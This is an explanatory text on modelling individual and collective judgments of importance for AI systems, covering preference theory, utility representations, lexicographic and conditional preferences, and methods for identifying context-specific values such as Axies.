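# Modelling individual and collective judgments of importance for AI systems

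## What preferences, values and judgments of importance are

Preference modelling represents, in a form a computer can use, what a person or group considers better and worse. Economists and philosophers developed most of its concepts before computer scientists took them up. An AI system needs a preference model whenever it chooses on somebody's behalf. *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* (Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani, 2014) mentions recommender systems, personal assistants, configurators (programs that assemble a product from compatible parts) and autonomous machines such as Mars rovers.

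A user could give an assistant that orders her lunch an instruction for each case, such as "no steak" or "nothing above ten euros", but the canteen will eventually offer something that no instruction covers. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that AI systems should be aligned with human values partly because people cannot anticipate or specify every scenario. A model of the user's priorities can handle such cases because it can rank dishes she has never seen. Without one, the assistant still has to order something, so it falls back on the developer's defaults.

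The model may be explicit or implicit. In an explicit model, as Tzeng and Dignum describe it, the builder translates values into a structured form, such as logical rules or a utility function that assigns each option a number. An implicit model relies on patterns in data and contains no separate representation of any value. It may predict the user's orders well, but she can't see whether the assistant avoids steak for her health or to save money. She can inspect and correct an explicit model, though someone must first decide which values to include.

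### Preferences, choices and desires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". An evaluation concerns what is better or worse, so a belief about the calories in a dish is not a preference. A subjective evaluation belongs to a person or a group, unlike the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. Because a preference is comparative, it differs from a desire, which concerns a single item. Knowing that the user desires both the salad and the pizza does not tell the assistant which one to order.

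Choices are actions, and in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences through them, without any reference to states of mind. A strong tradition in economics, known as revealed preference, still infers preferences from observed behaviour. The encyclopedia's example of a polite dinner guest shows where this goes wrong. Erna takes nothing when she is offered the last apple in the bowl, but she would have taken the apple if there had been an orange as well. An observer who infers her preferences from her choices alone has to conclude that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. She likes apples equally in both cases, but only in the first would she be taking the last piece of fruit. The observer can restore consistency by describing the option as "the last apple", but this requires knowledge of table manners that the record of choices does not contain.

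Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Somebody who picks a course of study acts on what she expects it to lead to, and she may be mistaken. People also have preferences where they have no choice, for example about which prize they win in a lottery. Defenders of the behavioural reading answer that economics should not concern itself with mental processes and needs only the regularities in what people do. This may well be enough for predicting next week's orders. An assistant that acts for its user in new circumstances has a harder task, because the user's beliefs and social setting can change while her preferences stay the same.

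### Values and norms

Even a correct list of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who ranks career above relationships, a ranking that looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. The paper describes values as what people care about, and norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour.

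The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires are among the most widely used in this area, defines values as beliefs about desirable goals in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023). Values serve as standards for judging actions, people and policies, and they apply across situations. Honesty, for example, may be relevant at work, in sport and among friends. Norms and attitudes are narrower and usually refer to particular actions, objects or situations. "No meat in this canteen on Fridays" is a norm. A diner can follow it without caring about the value behind it, such as animal welfare, and can hold that value where no such rule exists.

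Values and norms are separate, so they can diverge. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) study this in sociotechnical systems, where people, organisations and software act together. As remedies, they propose refining the norms and influencing the members' values. The second remedy is more contentious because a system built to follow people's values would also help shape them.

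Most actions bear on several values. In Schwartz's example, attending church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of pleasure, stimulation and self-direction. A person may hold all seven values, so whether she attends depends on their relative importance to her and on how relevant each one is to the occasion. Schwartz (2022) adds that people are seldom aware of their values in everyday decisions until two of them conflict, which is one reason they find questions about their priorities hard to answer.

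### Three judgments about one lunch

Suppose the canteen offers a salad for nine euros and a pizza for six, and the user wants the salad. She might express three different judgments about this lunch, and the assistant would need different data to learn each.

| Judgment | What it concerns | Data that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| "I prefer the salad to the pizza." | The two options, all things considered | Her choice, or her answer when asked to compare them |
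| "The salad serves health better than the pizza." | How far each option promotes one value (her interpretation of health) | Her rating of each dish for health, and the facts about the dishes that she counts |
| "Health matters more to me than cost." | The priority between two values | Cases in which health and cost pull apart, or direct questions about importance |

Any one of these can change without the others changing. On a day when she craves melted cheese, she may prefer the pizza but still hold the other two judgments. A colleague may agree that the salad is healthier but care more about the three euros. People who share a priority may also interpret it differently. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes two people who both put security first, though one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control.

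A food example in the same paper shows how little a single choice may reveal about importance. Somebody eats lettuce rather than steak because lettuce is healthier, more sustainable and cheaper. All three values favour lettuce, so the choice fits any order of priority among them. If the same person lives where asparagus grows and chooses it over lettuce because it is more sustainable, despite its higher price, that choice does suggest that she prioritises sustainability over economy. Even then, the inference depends on how she interprets the choice, because the purchase would have looked the same if she had merely liked the taste or thought asparagus was healthier.

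For the same reason, Schwartz considers it hazardous to infer basic priorities from opinions on particular issues. A respondent who names free speech as the most important goal for the country may be tolerant of others, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears government control. Asking respondents for their reasons helps but does not remove the difficulty. AlgoSoc's *Value preferences estimation and disambiguation in hybrid participatory systems* (2025) notes that people's choices in public consultations do not always match the motivations they give.

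A numerical judgment of importance, such as "health counts double", is incomplete without the units in which each value is measured. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates one agent's priorities with the formula 2x + y, in which x and y measure how well an option serves two values. Suppose x is health and y is cheapness, both on a scale from 0 to 10, and the salad scores 7 and 3 while the pizza scores 4 and 8. The salad wins, with 2 × 7 + 3 = 17 against 2 × 4 + 8 = 16. If health is instead recorded on a scale from 0 to 1 and the formula stays the same, the salad gets 1.4 + 3 = 4.4 and the pizza gets 0.8 + 8 = 8.8, so the pizza wins although neither the food nor the user has changed. To restore the original order and margin, the weight on health has to rise from 2 to 20. Pigozzi and colleagues warn more generally that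 a comparison of importance, which they treat as a second-order preference (an ordering of orderings), is intuitively appealing but is not "primitive information" from which to construct a decision model.

Scholars disagree about whether people have settled priorities. Schwartz holds that a person's values form an ordered system that characterises her. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that reasons have no weights until people assign them in the course of deciding. Some psychologists likewise argue that people construct their overall preferences when asked, and that the framing of the question influences the result. Context matters on either view, since a person may generally value freedom above safety but reverse the order during a pandemic. If priorities are stable, more data should make an estimate of them more accurate. But if people construct them while deciding, extra data from one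 setting may not help predict their priorities in the next, and the system's builder has to record the setting along with the answer.

### What people value and what ought to be done

"The user ranks health above cost" is descriptive, and evidence about her can confirm or refute it. "The assistant ought to order the salad" is normative, and evidence about her priorities cannot establish it without a further premise, such as that an assistant ought to follow its user's priorities when nobody else is affected. That premise is plausible for an assistant ordering lunch, but much less so for one allocating hospital beds.

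Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that alignment research often overlooks this difference. They distinguish what people actually care about from what people should do to maximise utility, and argue that methods drawn from rational choice theory answer the second question. Of the 94 alignment papers they read, 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences in their place. These figures are rough. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a paper defined values in 75% of cases and on whether it relied on preferences or principles in 86%, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.22 and 0.47 respectively. The search for papers also started from four heavily cited ones, most of them about learning from human feedback, so a large share of preference-based work was to be expected.

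A builder who wants the model to guide action can choose among several targets. One is the person's actual preferences, including the misinformed and self-defeating ones. Another is the preferences she would have after calm deliberation with full information, but these are hard to determine, and outsiders who decide which of her preferences count risk paternalism. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the target and proposes normative standards suited to the system's social role, which the people concerned would negotiate and agree on. Data about the user help with all of these targets but cannot determine which one the builder should choose.

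### Individual and collective judgments

An individual judgment is one that a single person holds. For example, Amber thinks that safety matters more than freedom in deciding on pandemic rules. A collective judgment is one that somebody attributes to a group using a stated procedure. Suppose Amber and four others take part in a consultation, three of the five think freedom matters more, and the organisers use majority rule. The group's judgment is then that freedom matters more than safety. Amber does not share this judgment, but that does not mean she has made a mistake.

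A collective judgment depends on the rule for combining individual judgments and on who takes part. In 2023, 137,622 people took part in Paris's participatory budget, a vote by residents on how to spend part of the city's money. Abia and colleagues put this at around 6.5% of the population. The result shows what the participants favoured, but calling it the judgment of Paris requires a further argument. Tzeng and Dignum treat what a group's judgment should mean in such cases as a normative question, not merely a problem of optimisation.

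### The steps from judgments to a working system

Building and using a model of this kind involves eight steps.

1. Form: choose the mathematical shape of one person's preferences.
2. Values: name the values that matter in the setting and fix what each one means.
3. Data: collect choices, ratings or stated reasons.
4. Fitting: estimate the person's priorities from the data.
5. Testing: see whether the fitted model predicts judgments it has not yet met.
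6. Combining: produce a collective judgment from many individual ones.
7. Deciding: turn the result into actions or norms.
8. Checking: compare the finished system with the people it is supposed to represent.

Researchers in multi-agent systems, the study of several artificial agents or people acting in a shared environment, call part of this work value inference. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) divides it into three stages. Value identification finds the values relevant to a context. Value system estimation uses each person's actions and justifications to infer how they prioritise those values. Value system aggregation combines the individual systems into one for the group, or into several if people cluster around different views.

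Amber is an example from their paper, which uses her to show why the stages belong together. Her estimated priorities differ noticeably from those of society, and her software agent looks for the cause. The list of values may have omitted something she cares about, or the agent may have misread her behaviour. She may also dispute that she differs from society, in which case the aggregation needs rechecking. Each explanation requires the agent to return to a different stage, and it has to question Amber to find out which explanation applies. The difference may also remain after these checks because she really does disagree with the majority.

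This scheme has no separate stage for one of the three lunch judgments. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that value inference does not cover value learning, the task of learning from human examples how far a decision accords with a value. An assistant could know that its user puts health above cost and still have to learn that she considers the salad healthier.

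## Choosing a mathematical form for one person's preferences

Before an assistant can learn a user's priorities, its builder has to choose how to represent them, such as a list of comparisons, a number for each option, a set of weights or a table of conditional rules. A form that assumes more about the user settles more cases from less data, but if those assumptions are wrong, the assistant will make mistakes that extra data cannot correct.

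### Partial and complete orders

The weakest form in common use records only which options are at least as good as which others. If the user finds the salad at least as good as the pizza but not the reverse, she strictly prefers the salad. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. The relation is a preorder if every option is at least as good as itself and the comparisons are transitive, so that if the salad is at least as good as the pizza and the pizza is at least as good as the soup, the salad is at least as good as the soup. A preorder in which no two different options tie is a partial order. A preorder may have gaps, which are pairs the user ranks neither way, and is complete if it has none.

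Many decisions do not require completeness. Someone who prefers one of five dishes to all the others does not need to rank the other four. If a decision does depend on a missing comparison, it matters why the comparison is missing. She may not have thought about the two options, in which case asking her will reveal her view. Or she may be unable to compare their merits on a common scale, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

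The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap any stamp for one she prefers. She enters a shop with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She leaves with the stamp she brought and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she would always pay something for a preferred stamp, whatever she has already spent. Transitivity of indifference is easier to doubt. Nobody can taste a single grain of sugar, so a coffee drinker may be indifferent between neighbouring cups in a series of 1,000, each with one more grain than the one before, and still clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

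### Ordinal utility

A utility function represents an order if it gives A a higher number than B exactly when the user prefers A to B, and equal numbers exactly when she is indifferent. On a finite menu, every complete and transitive order has such a function. The builder can score each dish by counting the dishes it is at least as good as, including itself, which gives 3 for the salad, 2 for the pizza and 1 for the soup. Only complete and transitive orders can be represented this way, because any two numbers can be compared and the ordering of numbers is transitive.

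The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would also represent this order. Any numbers that preserve the order will do, so the size of the gap between two dishes' numbers has no meaning. An assistant that only has to pick the best dish available doesn't need that information. Infinite sets of options need a further condition, continuity, which means that sufficiently small changes to two options never reverse a strict preference between them. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over bundles of goods have a continuous utility function.

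The coffee drinker's preferences need a different model, because representing indifference as equal utility would make it transitive. One remedy is to add a threshold, so that she prefers A to B only if u(A) − u(B) exceeds a fixed amount. If each grain lowers utility by one unit and the threshold is 50, she is indifferent between neighbouring cups but prefers the first cup to the last.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

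Ordinal utility is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the canteen often runs out of salad and serves soup instead, so ordering salad gives a 70% chance of salad and a 30% chance of soup. Pizza is always available. The user's ranking of the three dishes does not determine whether the assistant should order salad or pizza.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern therefore started from preferences between lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability. In its usual modern version, their theorem of 1944 has four axioms:

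- Completeness: the user can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she finds lottery P at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, she finds P at least as good as R.
- Continuity: if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good to her as Q.
- Independence: if she prefers P to Q, she also prefers a mixture of P and R to a mixture of Q and R in the same proportions, whatever R is.

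When her preferences satisfy all four, each outcome x has a utility u(x), and she prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The HET Website, a reference on the history of economic thought, divides the proof into two parts, first constructing a utility function on lotteries and then showing that this function has the form of an expectation.

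The lunch example shows why this works. If the salad has a utility of 1 and the soup 0, the assistant can ask the user what chance of salad, with soup otherwise, would be as good as getting the pizza for sure. Pigozzi and colleagues call this type of question a standard gamble. If she answers 80%, the pizza has a utility of 0.8. By independence, she can replace the pizza in any lottery with that gamble, so an even chance of pizza or soup becomes a 40% chance of salad and a 60% chance of soup. Every lottery over the dishes can be reduced this way to a chance of salad, with soup otherwise, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance. The risky salad order has a utility of 0.7, which is less than the pizza's 0.8, so the assistant should order the pizza.

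The builder was free to choose only the two anchors, 1 for the salad and 0 for the soup. Her 80% is a fact about her preferences, and it places the pizza four fifths of the way from the soup to the salad. If the salad is set at 60 and the soup at 10, the pizza is at 50 and the risky order is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45, still less than the pizza. In this sense the scale is unique up to a positive linear change, u′ = au + b with a > 0. Squaring the original numbers gives 1, 0.64 and 0, which keeps the order of the dishes but ranks the risky order above the pizza (0.7 against 0.64), so it misrepresents her preferences.

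A linear change of scale preserves ratios of differences, so the step from soup to pizza is four times the step from pizza to salad on both scales. The claim that pizza is five times as good as soup is true on only one of them. Because the zero and unit are arbitrary, comparing two people's utilities requires a further assumption. The figure of 0.8 also does not measure pleasure, since the user may like pizza almost as much as salad or may just dislike gambling on her lunch.

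Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. The economist Maurice Allais offered people a choice between one million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many choose the certain million. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function is consistent with both preferences, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of one million removed from each option. Defenders of the axiom regard this pattern as an error. Treating it as an error may be right for an assistant that advises its user, but an assistant that predicts the user's choices has to reproduce it.

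The theorem also assumes the probabilities are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern treated them as objective chances, while others treat them as degrees of belief. An assistant that only guesses how often the salad runs out needs to treat that probability as a degree of belief.

### Additive utility over several attributes

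An assistant cannot store a separate number for every dish it might meet. Twenty yes-or-no attributes already allow 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. The usual solution is to score each attribute separately and add the results:

u(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i in dish x, and uᵢ converts that level into a score from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. The importance weight wᵢ is how much that score counts, and the weights sum to 1. If the attributes are values, the levels come from the user's interpretation, for example how healthy she considers the salad.

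Adding a person's scores for separate attributes is legitimate only if the attributes do not interact in her preferences. For choices without risk, the basic requirement is preferential independence, which means that her ranking of the levels of some attributes, with the others held fixed, does not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. If her preferences are continuous and at least three attributes matter to her, preferential independence for every group of attributes is sufficient. If only two matter, the model builder also has to check that her trade-offs between them are consistent across the scale.

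*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a diner who violates the requirement because he wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. To match both choices, an additive model would have to score white wine both higher and lower than red.

Ranking lotteries with an additive utility requires a stronger condition than ranking certain outcomes. The condition is additive independence, which means that the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each component the same probabilities. For example, one lottery offers an even chance of fish soup with white wine or vegetable soup with red wine, and another offers an even chance of fish soup with red wine or vegetable soup with white wine. Each soup and each wine has a 50% chance in both lotteries, so an additive utility gives them the same value. But the diner would clearly choose the first,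 because the wine always suits the soup.

A model can often stay mostly additive even when some attributes interact. Generalised additive models, which Pigozzi and colleagues survey, score each group of interacting attributes and add up the scores. The diner's model would have a table of four numbers for the combinations of soup and wine, plus a separate score for price. Adding scores still assumes that enough of one thing can make up for a lack of another, and some sensible compromises never rank first, whatever linear weights are used.

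### What a weight means

Under the formula 2x + y, recording health from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 10 turned an order for salad into an order for pizza. A change in the range of the options can do the same even if the units stay the same. Suppose the user gives health a weight of 0.6 and price a weight of 0.4. Health is scored from 0 to 10, with 7 for the salad and 4 for the pizza. The salad costs nine euros and the pizza six. The assistant scores price from 0 for the most expensive dish on the menu, a steak at fifteen euros, to 1 for the cheapest, at five. The kitchen then drops the steak, and the most expensive dish now costs ten euros.

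| Prices on the menu | Salad | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| €5 to €15 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.66 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60 |
| €5 to €10 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

Removing the steak from the menu makes the assistant switch to pizza, even though the user never wanted the steak. The three-euro difference between the salad and the pizza used to cover 30% of the price scale and now covers 60%, but the weight on price is still 0.4. With the steak on the menu, the weights implied that one point of health was worth €1.50. Keeping that rate on the shorter scale requires weights of 0.75 for health and 0.25 for price, which give the salad a score of 0.575 and the pizza 0.50.

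The question "how important is price to you?" is therefore incomplete. In swing weighting, the interviewer asks about specific changes instead. The interviewer describes an imaginary lunch with the worst level of each attribute, here a health score of 0 and a price of fifteen euros, and asks which attribute the user would first raise to its best level. She chooses health, so that swing gets 100 points. The interviewer then asks how many points the price swing from fifteen euros to five is worth by comparison. If she says 67, dividing each score by the total gives weights of about 0.6 for health and 0.4 for price. Without the steak, the price swing is half as large and should get about 33 points, giving the corrected weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

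In practice, people adjust their weights less than the theory requires when an attribute's range changes. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found this with both weighting methods it tested, though the bias was smaller with a regression procedure than when subjects stated ratios directly. Swing weights respond to the range better than direct ratings of importance, but still too little. Pairwise importance scales, which ask how much more important one value is than another, can produce the same error unless the question names the ranges. A builder should therefore store the ranges with the weights and recalculate the weights when the available options change.

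### Strict priority

Some users would reject any rate of exchange between values. For example, a low price would not make food containing peanuts acceptable to a person with a peanut allergy. A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, compares options on the most important value and considers the next value only if they tie.

Weights can reproduce this when there are only a few discrete levels. If health and cheapness each take whole numbers from 0 to 10, a weight of 11 on health and 1 on cheapness always puts health first, because one step in health outweighs the whole range of cheapness. When health varies continuously, no weight is large enough, because a sufficiently small advantage in health will lose to a large advantage in price. No other utility function works either. At each level of health, a cheap dish must have a higher utility than an expensive one, so each level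 takes up its own interval on the number line, and these intervals cannot overlap. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more levels of health than fractions, so the intervals cannot all fit.

Strict priority also produces odd decisions. If health comes first, a dish that scores 7.1 and costs fifteen euros beats one that scores 7.0 and costs five. An assistant that puts allergy safety strictly first would pay any price to lower the risk of contamination by one in a billion. Treating small differences as ties can make the assistant's preferences circular, like the stamp collector's. Suppose health differences of less than one point count as ties, and three dishes score 7.0, 6.4 and 5.8 at nine, eight and seven euros. The eight-euro dish beats the nine-euro dish on price, and the seven-euro dish beats the eight-euro dish on price, but the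 nine-euro dish beats the seven-euro dish on health. A fixed minimum, such as "no peanuts among the ingredients", avoids this circularity, and weights can then rank the dishes that pass.

### Conditional preferences

The diner whose choice of wine depends on the soup can state his preferences easily, though not as weights. Boutilier and colleagues designed conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, for people like him. Each attribute has a table that ranks its levels, and an arrow leads to it from every attribute on which this ranking depends. Each ranking applies with everything else held equal. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. These statements produce a complete order:

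1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

The wine table puts 1 above 2 and 3 above 4. The soup table puts 2 above 3, because they differ only in the soup. Getting the wrong soup is therefore worse than getting the wrong wine, although nobody asked the diner which matters more. An attribute takes priority over any attribute whose preferences depend on it, and the builder should check that the user agrees.

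The example can also include a main course. The diner prefers meat to fish, and he wants fish soup only if the main course is meat. To find the best dinner, a program starts with the main course and follows the arrows, choosing meat, fish soup and white wine. If the kitchen has no meat, the program chooses fish, vegetable soup and red wine. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Comparing two given dinners is harder. The diner's statements do not determine whether meat with vegetable soup and white wine is better than fish with vegetable soup and red wine, since the first goes against his preferences for soup and wine and the second goes against his preference for meat. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that such comparisons are NP-hard even in networks without loops, which means that no known method is fast in every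 case.

A CP-net without loops and without indifference is always consistent, but one with indifference can be inconsistent. Suppose the diner says that he is indifferent between the soups and still wants the wine to match. He must then find the two soups equally good with red wine, and equally good with white. Fish soup with white wine is better than fish soup with red, which is as good as vegetable soup with red. Vegetable soup with red is better than vegetable soup with white, which is as good as fish soup with white. Fish soup with white wine would therefore have to be better than itself, so no ranking fits. He probably meant only that the pair should match, and the builder should treat soup and wine as one attribute.

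### Incomplete preferences and several utility functions

A builder who does not want to assume completeness can still use numbers. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who cannot compare every pair of options. In one such representation, a preferred option always has a higher number, but a higher number does not always indicate a preference, so the function alone does not show which pairs the person cannot compare. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, instead use a set of utility functions. The person prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

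Suppose the steak is back on the menu and the user can say only that the weight on health is between 0.4 and 0.7. The salad ranks higher if the weight is above 0.5 and the pizza ranks higher if it is below, so the model doesn't rank one above the other. Noodles at eight euros with a health score of 3 rank below both dishes at every weight in the range. The assistant can discard the noodles and ask the user one question, about the salad and the pizza.

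### The small-improvement argument

The small-improvement argument is an objection to treating an open pair as a tie, a move that would restore completeness and allow a single utility function. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with a choice between careers in corporate law and philosophy, neither of which seems better than the other. Another $1,000 in salary makes the legal career better than it was, but does not seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. So neither is better and they are not equal. Philosophers who think that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only possibilities conclude that the careers are incomparable.

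A sceptic can reply that the person does not know which career is better. If philosophy is ahead by the equivalent of $5,000, an extra $1,000 for the lawyer does not change which is better, and the careers are comparable after all. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance is unlikely. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. She would judge a slightly more fragrant tea better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. She knows how both drinks taste to her, so it is hard to see what fact she is missing. This reply is convincing for tastes but weaker for careers, where a person can easily be wrong about what suits her.

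The objection from vagueness, which does not depend on ignorance, is that "better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Suppose the lawyer's salary rises dollar by dollar from a level that makes law clearly worse to one that makes it clearly better. In between, there may be a range of salaries where neither "better" nor "worse" is definitely true, and an extra $1,000 may not be enough to leave that range. Espinoza (2008) concludes in *The small improvement argument* that the argument does not establish incomparability in the strict sense, because it does not distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. In later work, Chang accepts that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness and says that separate arguments are needed to rule vagueness out.

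Chang herself thinks such options are comparable, and proposes a fourth relation between them, being "on a par". It may be hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Mozart was plainly more creative than a very bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo to the bad one, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. If such a small step can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. This premise resembles the claim that losing one hair never makes a person bald, so the suspicion of vagueness applies here as well.

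The small-improvement argument therefore does not prove that the two careers are incomparable, but it gives a builder a reason not to record a tie. A model that assigned them equal numbers would let a trivial bonus decide the user's career. A set of utility functions avoids this, because one function might put philosophy ahead by the equivalent of $20,000 and another might put law ahead by as much, and an extra $1,000 would change neither ranking. What the assistant should do next still depends on which explanation is correct. If the user doesn't know which career is better for her, more information may help, but if the comparison is vague or the careers are incomparable, the assistant can only present both and leave the choice to her.

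### Which form suits which task

The builder's choice depends on what the assistant has to decide and on which questions its user can answer reliably.

| Form | Suitable task | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Partial order | Removing options that are clearly worse | Some comparisons, with gaps |
| Ordinal utility | Picking the best of a known list without risk | A full ranking |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility | Choosing under known risks | Choices between lotteries |
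| Additive weights | Scoring many new options whose attributes do not interact | Trade-offs or swing weights, with the ranges |
| Strict priority | Applying a requirement that nothing can offset | An order of values with clear, coarse levels |
| CP-net | Configuring a product or meal whose parts affect one another | Statements such as "white wine if the soup is fish" |
| Set of utility functions | Advising a user who cannot settle every comparison | Ranges of weights, or partial comparisons of lotteries |

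## Naming the values and fixing what each one means

An assistant can use a weight of 0.6 on health only after its builder has listed health as a value and decided which dishes count as healthy. Both steps can change the assistant's decisions as much as the weights do.

### General lists and values drawn from the context

A builder can start from a ready-made list. Schwartz's best-known list has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). According to Tzeng and Dignum, he combined theory with importance ratings from different cultures, using similarity structure analysis, which places values with similar patterns of ratings close together on a map. On Schwartz's circular map, conformity is next to tradition and opposite self-direction. Moral foundations theory,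 a psychological account of moral intuitions, has a shorter list: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

Converting scores between lists of moral foundations and personal values is risky. A meta-analysis described in Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?* found that the links between the two depend on the context in which people live.

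General lists of values let us compare people and decisions, and anyone can inspect them before the system runs. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, prefer predefined principles for this transparency, and warn that values learned from behaviour can inherit the biases of the data. However, general lists fit particular decisions poorly. Abia and colleagues point out that benevolence rarely matters when people choose food, whereas health and sustainability do, and neither has its own entry among Schwartz's ten values.

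Lists drawn from data can have the opposite problem of growing very long. *Values in the Wild* (2025) reports 3,307 distinct values in the replies of the AI assistant Claude and 2,483 that users stated explicitly in their messages. Every value in Schwartz's theory seemed to have an equivalent among the assistant's values, but the established human lists contained few values like "logical coherence", which matter a good deal in an assistant's work.

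Some builders combine the two approaches. *ValueCompass* (2024) describes a healthcare scenario and asks respondents to rate, from −2 to 2, how far an AI assistant should align with each value on a fixed list. Respondents can also answer "Irrelevant" to rule a value out for that scenario, but their ratings cannot add values to the list. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes a Barcelona hospital that started from the four standard values of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. In discussions, its doctors added cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life.

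### How Axies finds values in people's opinions

In *Axies*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) propose a procedure in which a small group of annotators and a language-processing program draw up a context-specific list of values. They start from a collection of opinions on one topic. One such collection contains 59,461 usable opinions from a Dutch consultation in spring 2020, which asked people which Covid-19 restrictions to lift and why. One participant who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors wrote, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." The participant names no value, but a reader can infer a concern for mental health.

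Each annotator first works alone. The program represents every opinion as a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then shows the annotator the opinion least similar to those the group has already seen and to the values she has already listed. Nobody could read all 59,461 opinions, and this order keeps her from reading the same point repeatedly. After each opinion she adds a value, revises one or moves on, and she stops when new opinions no longer change her list.

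The annotators then pool their lists. The program presents the most similar pair of values first, and the group merges the two, rewords them or keeps both. Finally, the group writes a defining goal for each remaining value. For example, mental health has the keywords "loneliness", "quality of life" and "stress", and its goal is to protect and improve one's emotional and psychological well-being.

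Six researchers, in two groups of three, applied the method to the Covid-19 opinions and to 3,221 opinions on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Each annotator spent about three hours per list. In an extended evaluation, the team compared the four resulting lists with Schwartz's ten values.

Two policy experts rated how much it would help a policy maker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They were not told which list each value came from. On each topic, they rated the values drawn from that topic significantly higher than Schwartz's values and those drawn from the other topic, and both differences were large. Some values, including fairness, were useful on both topics.

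The team also asked 72 crowd workers to rate how clear the values were and to label 100 opinions per topic with them. Workers rated Schwartz's values about as clear as the Covid-19 values and clearer than the energy values, some of which were specialised. But when labelling, they applied the context-specific values more often and agreed more about where they belonged. Agreement on Schwartz's values was poor, with only two of the ten reaching even a fair level. Agreement was low for all the lists, so recognising values in text remains difficult, even though a better list makes it easier.

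The two groups' lists for the same topic differed, but every value in one list shared at least one labelled opinion with a value in the other. This is a weak test of consistency, since one shared opinion is enough to pass. The annotators and experts were all highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands, and the two experts had already done a similar rating for the first evaluation. The experiments did not measure whether context-specific values predict people's choices better, but they do support using such values to discuss a single decision. A resident can probably rank landscape preservation against energy independence more easily than security against self-direction. A system builder who wants to compare a resident's priorities across many decisions still has a reason to use a general list.

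### A value system in four parts

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, define a value system as a combination of four things, (V, A, X, Ω):

- V is the set of values.
- A is the set of alternatives, or options.
- X is the decision matrix, which has a row for each option and a column for each value. Each entry is the person's rating of that option under that value, so X records her interpretation.
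- Ω is the list of importance weights, which are all above 0 and sum to 1.

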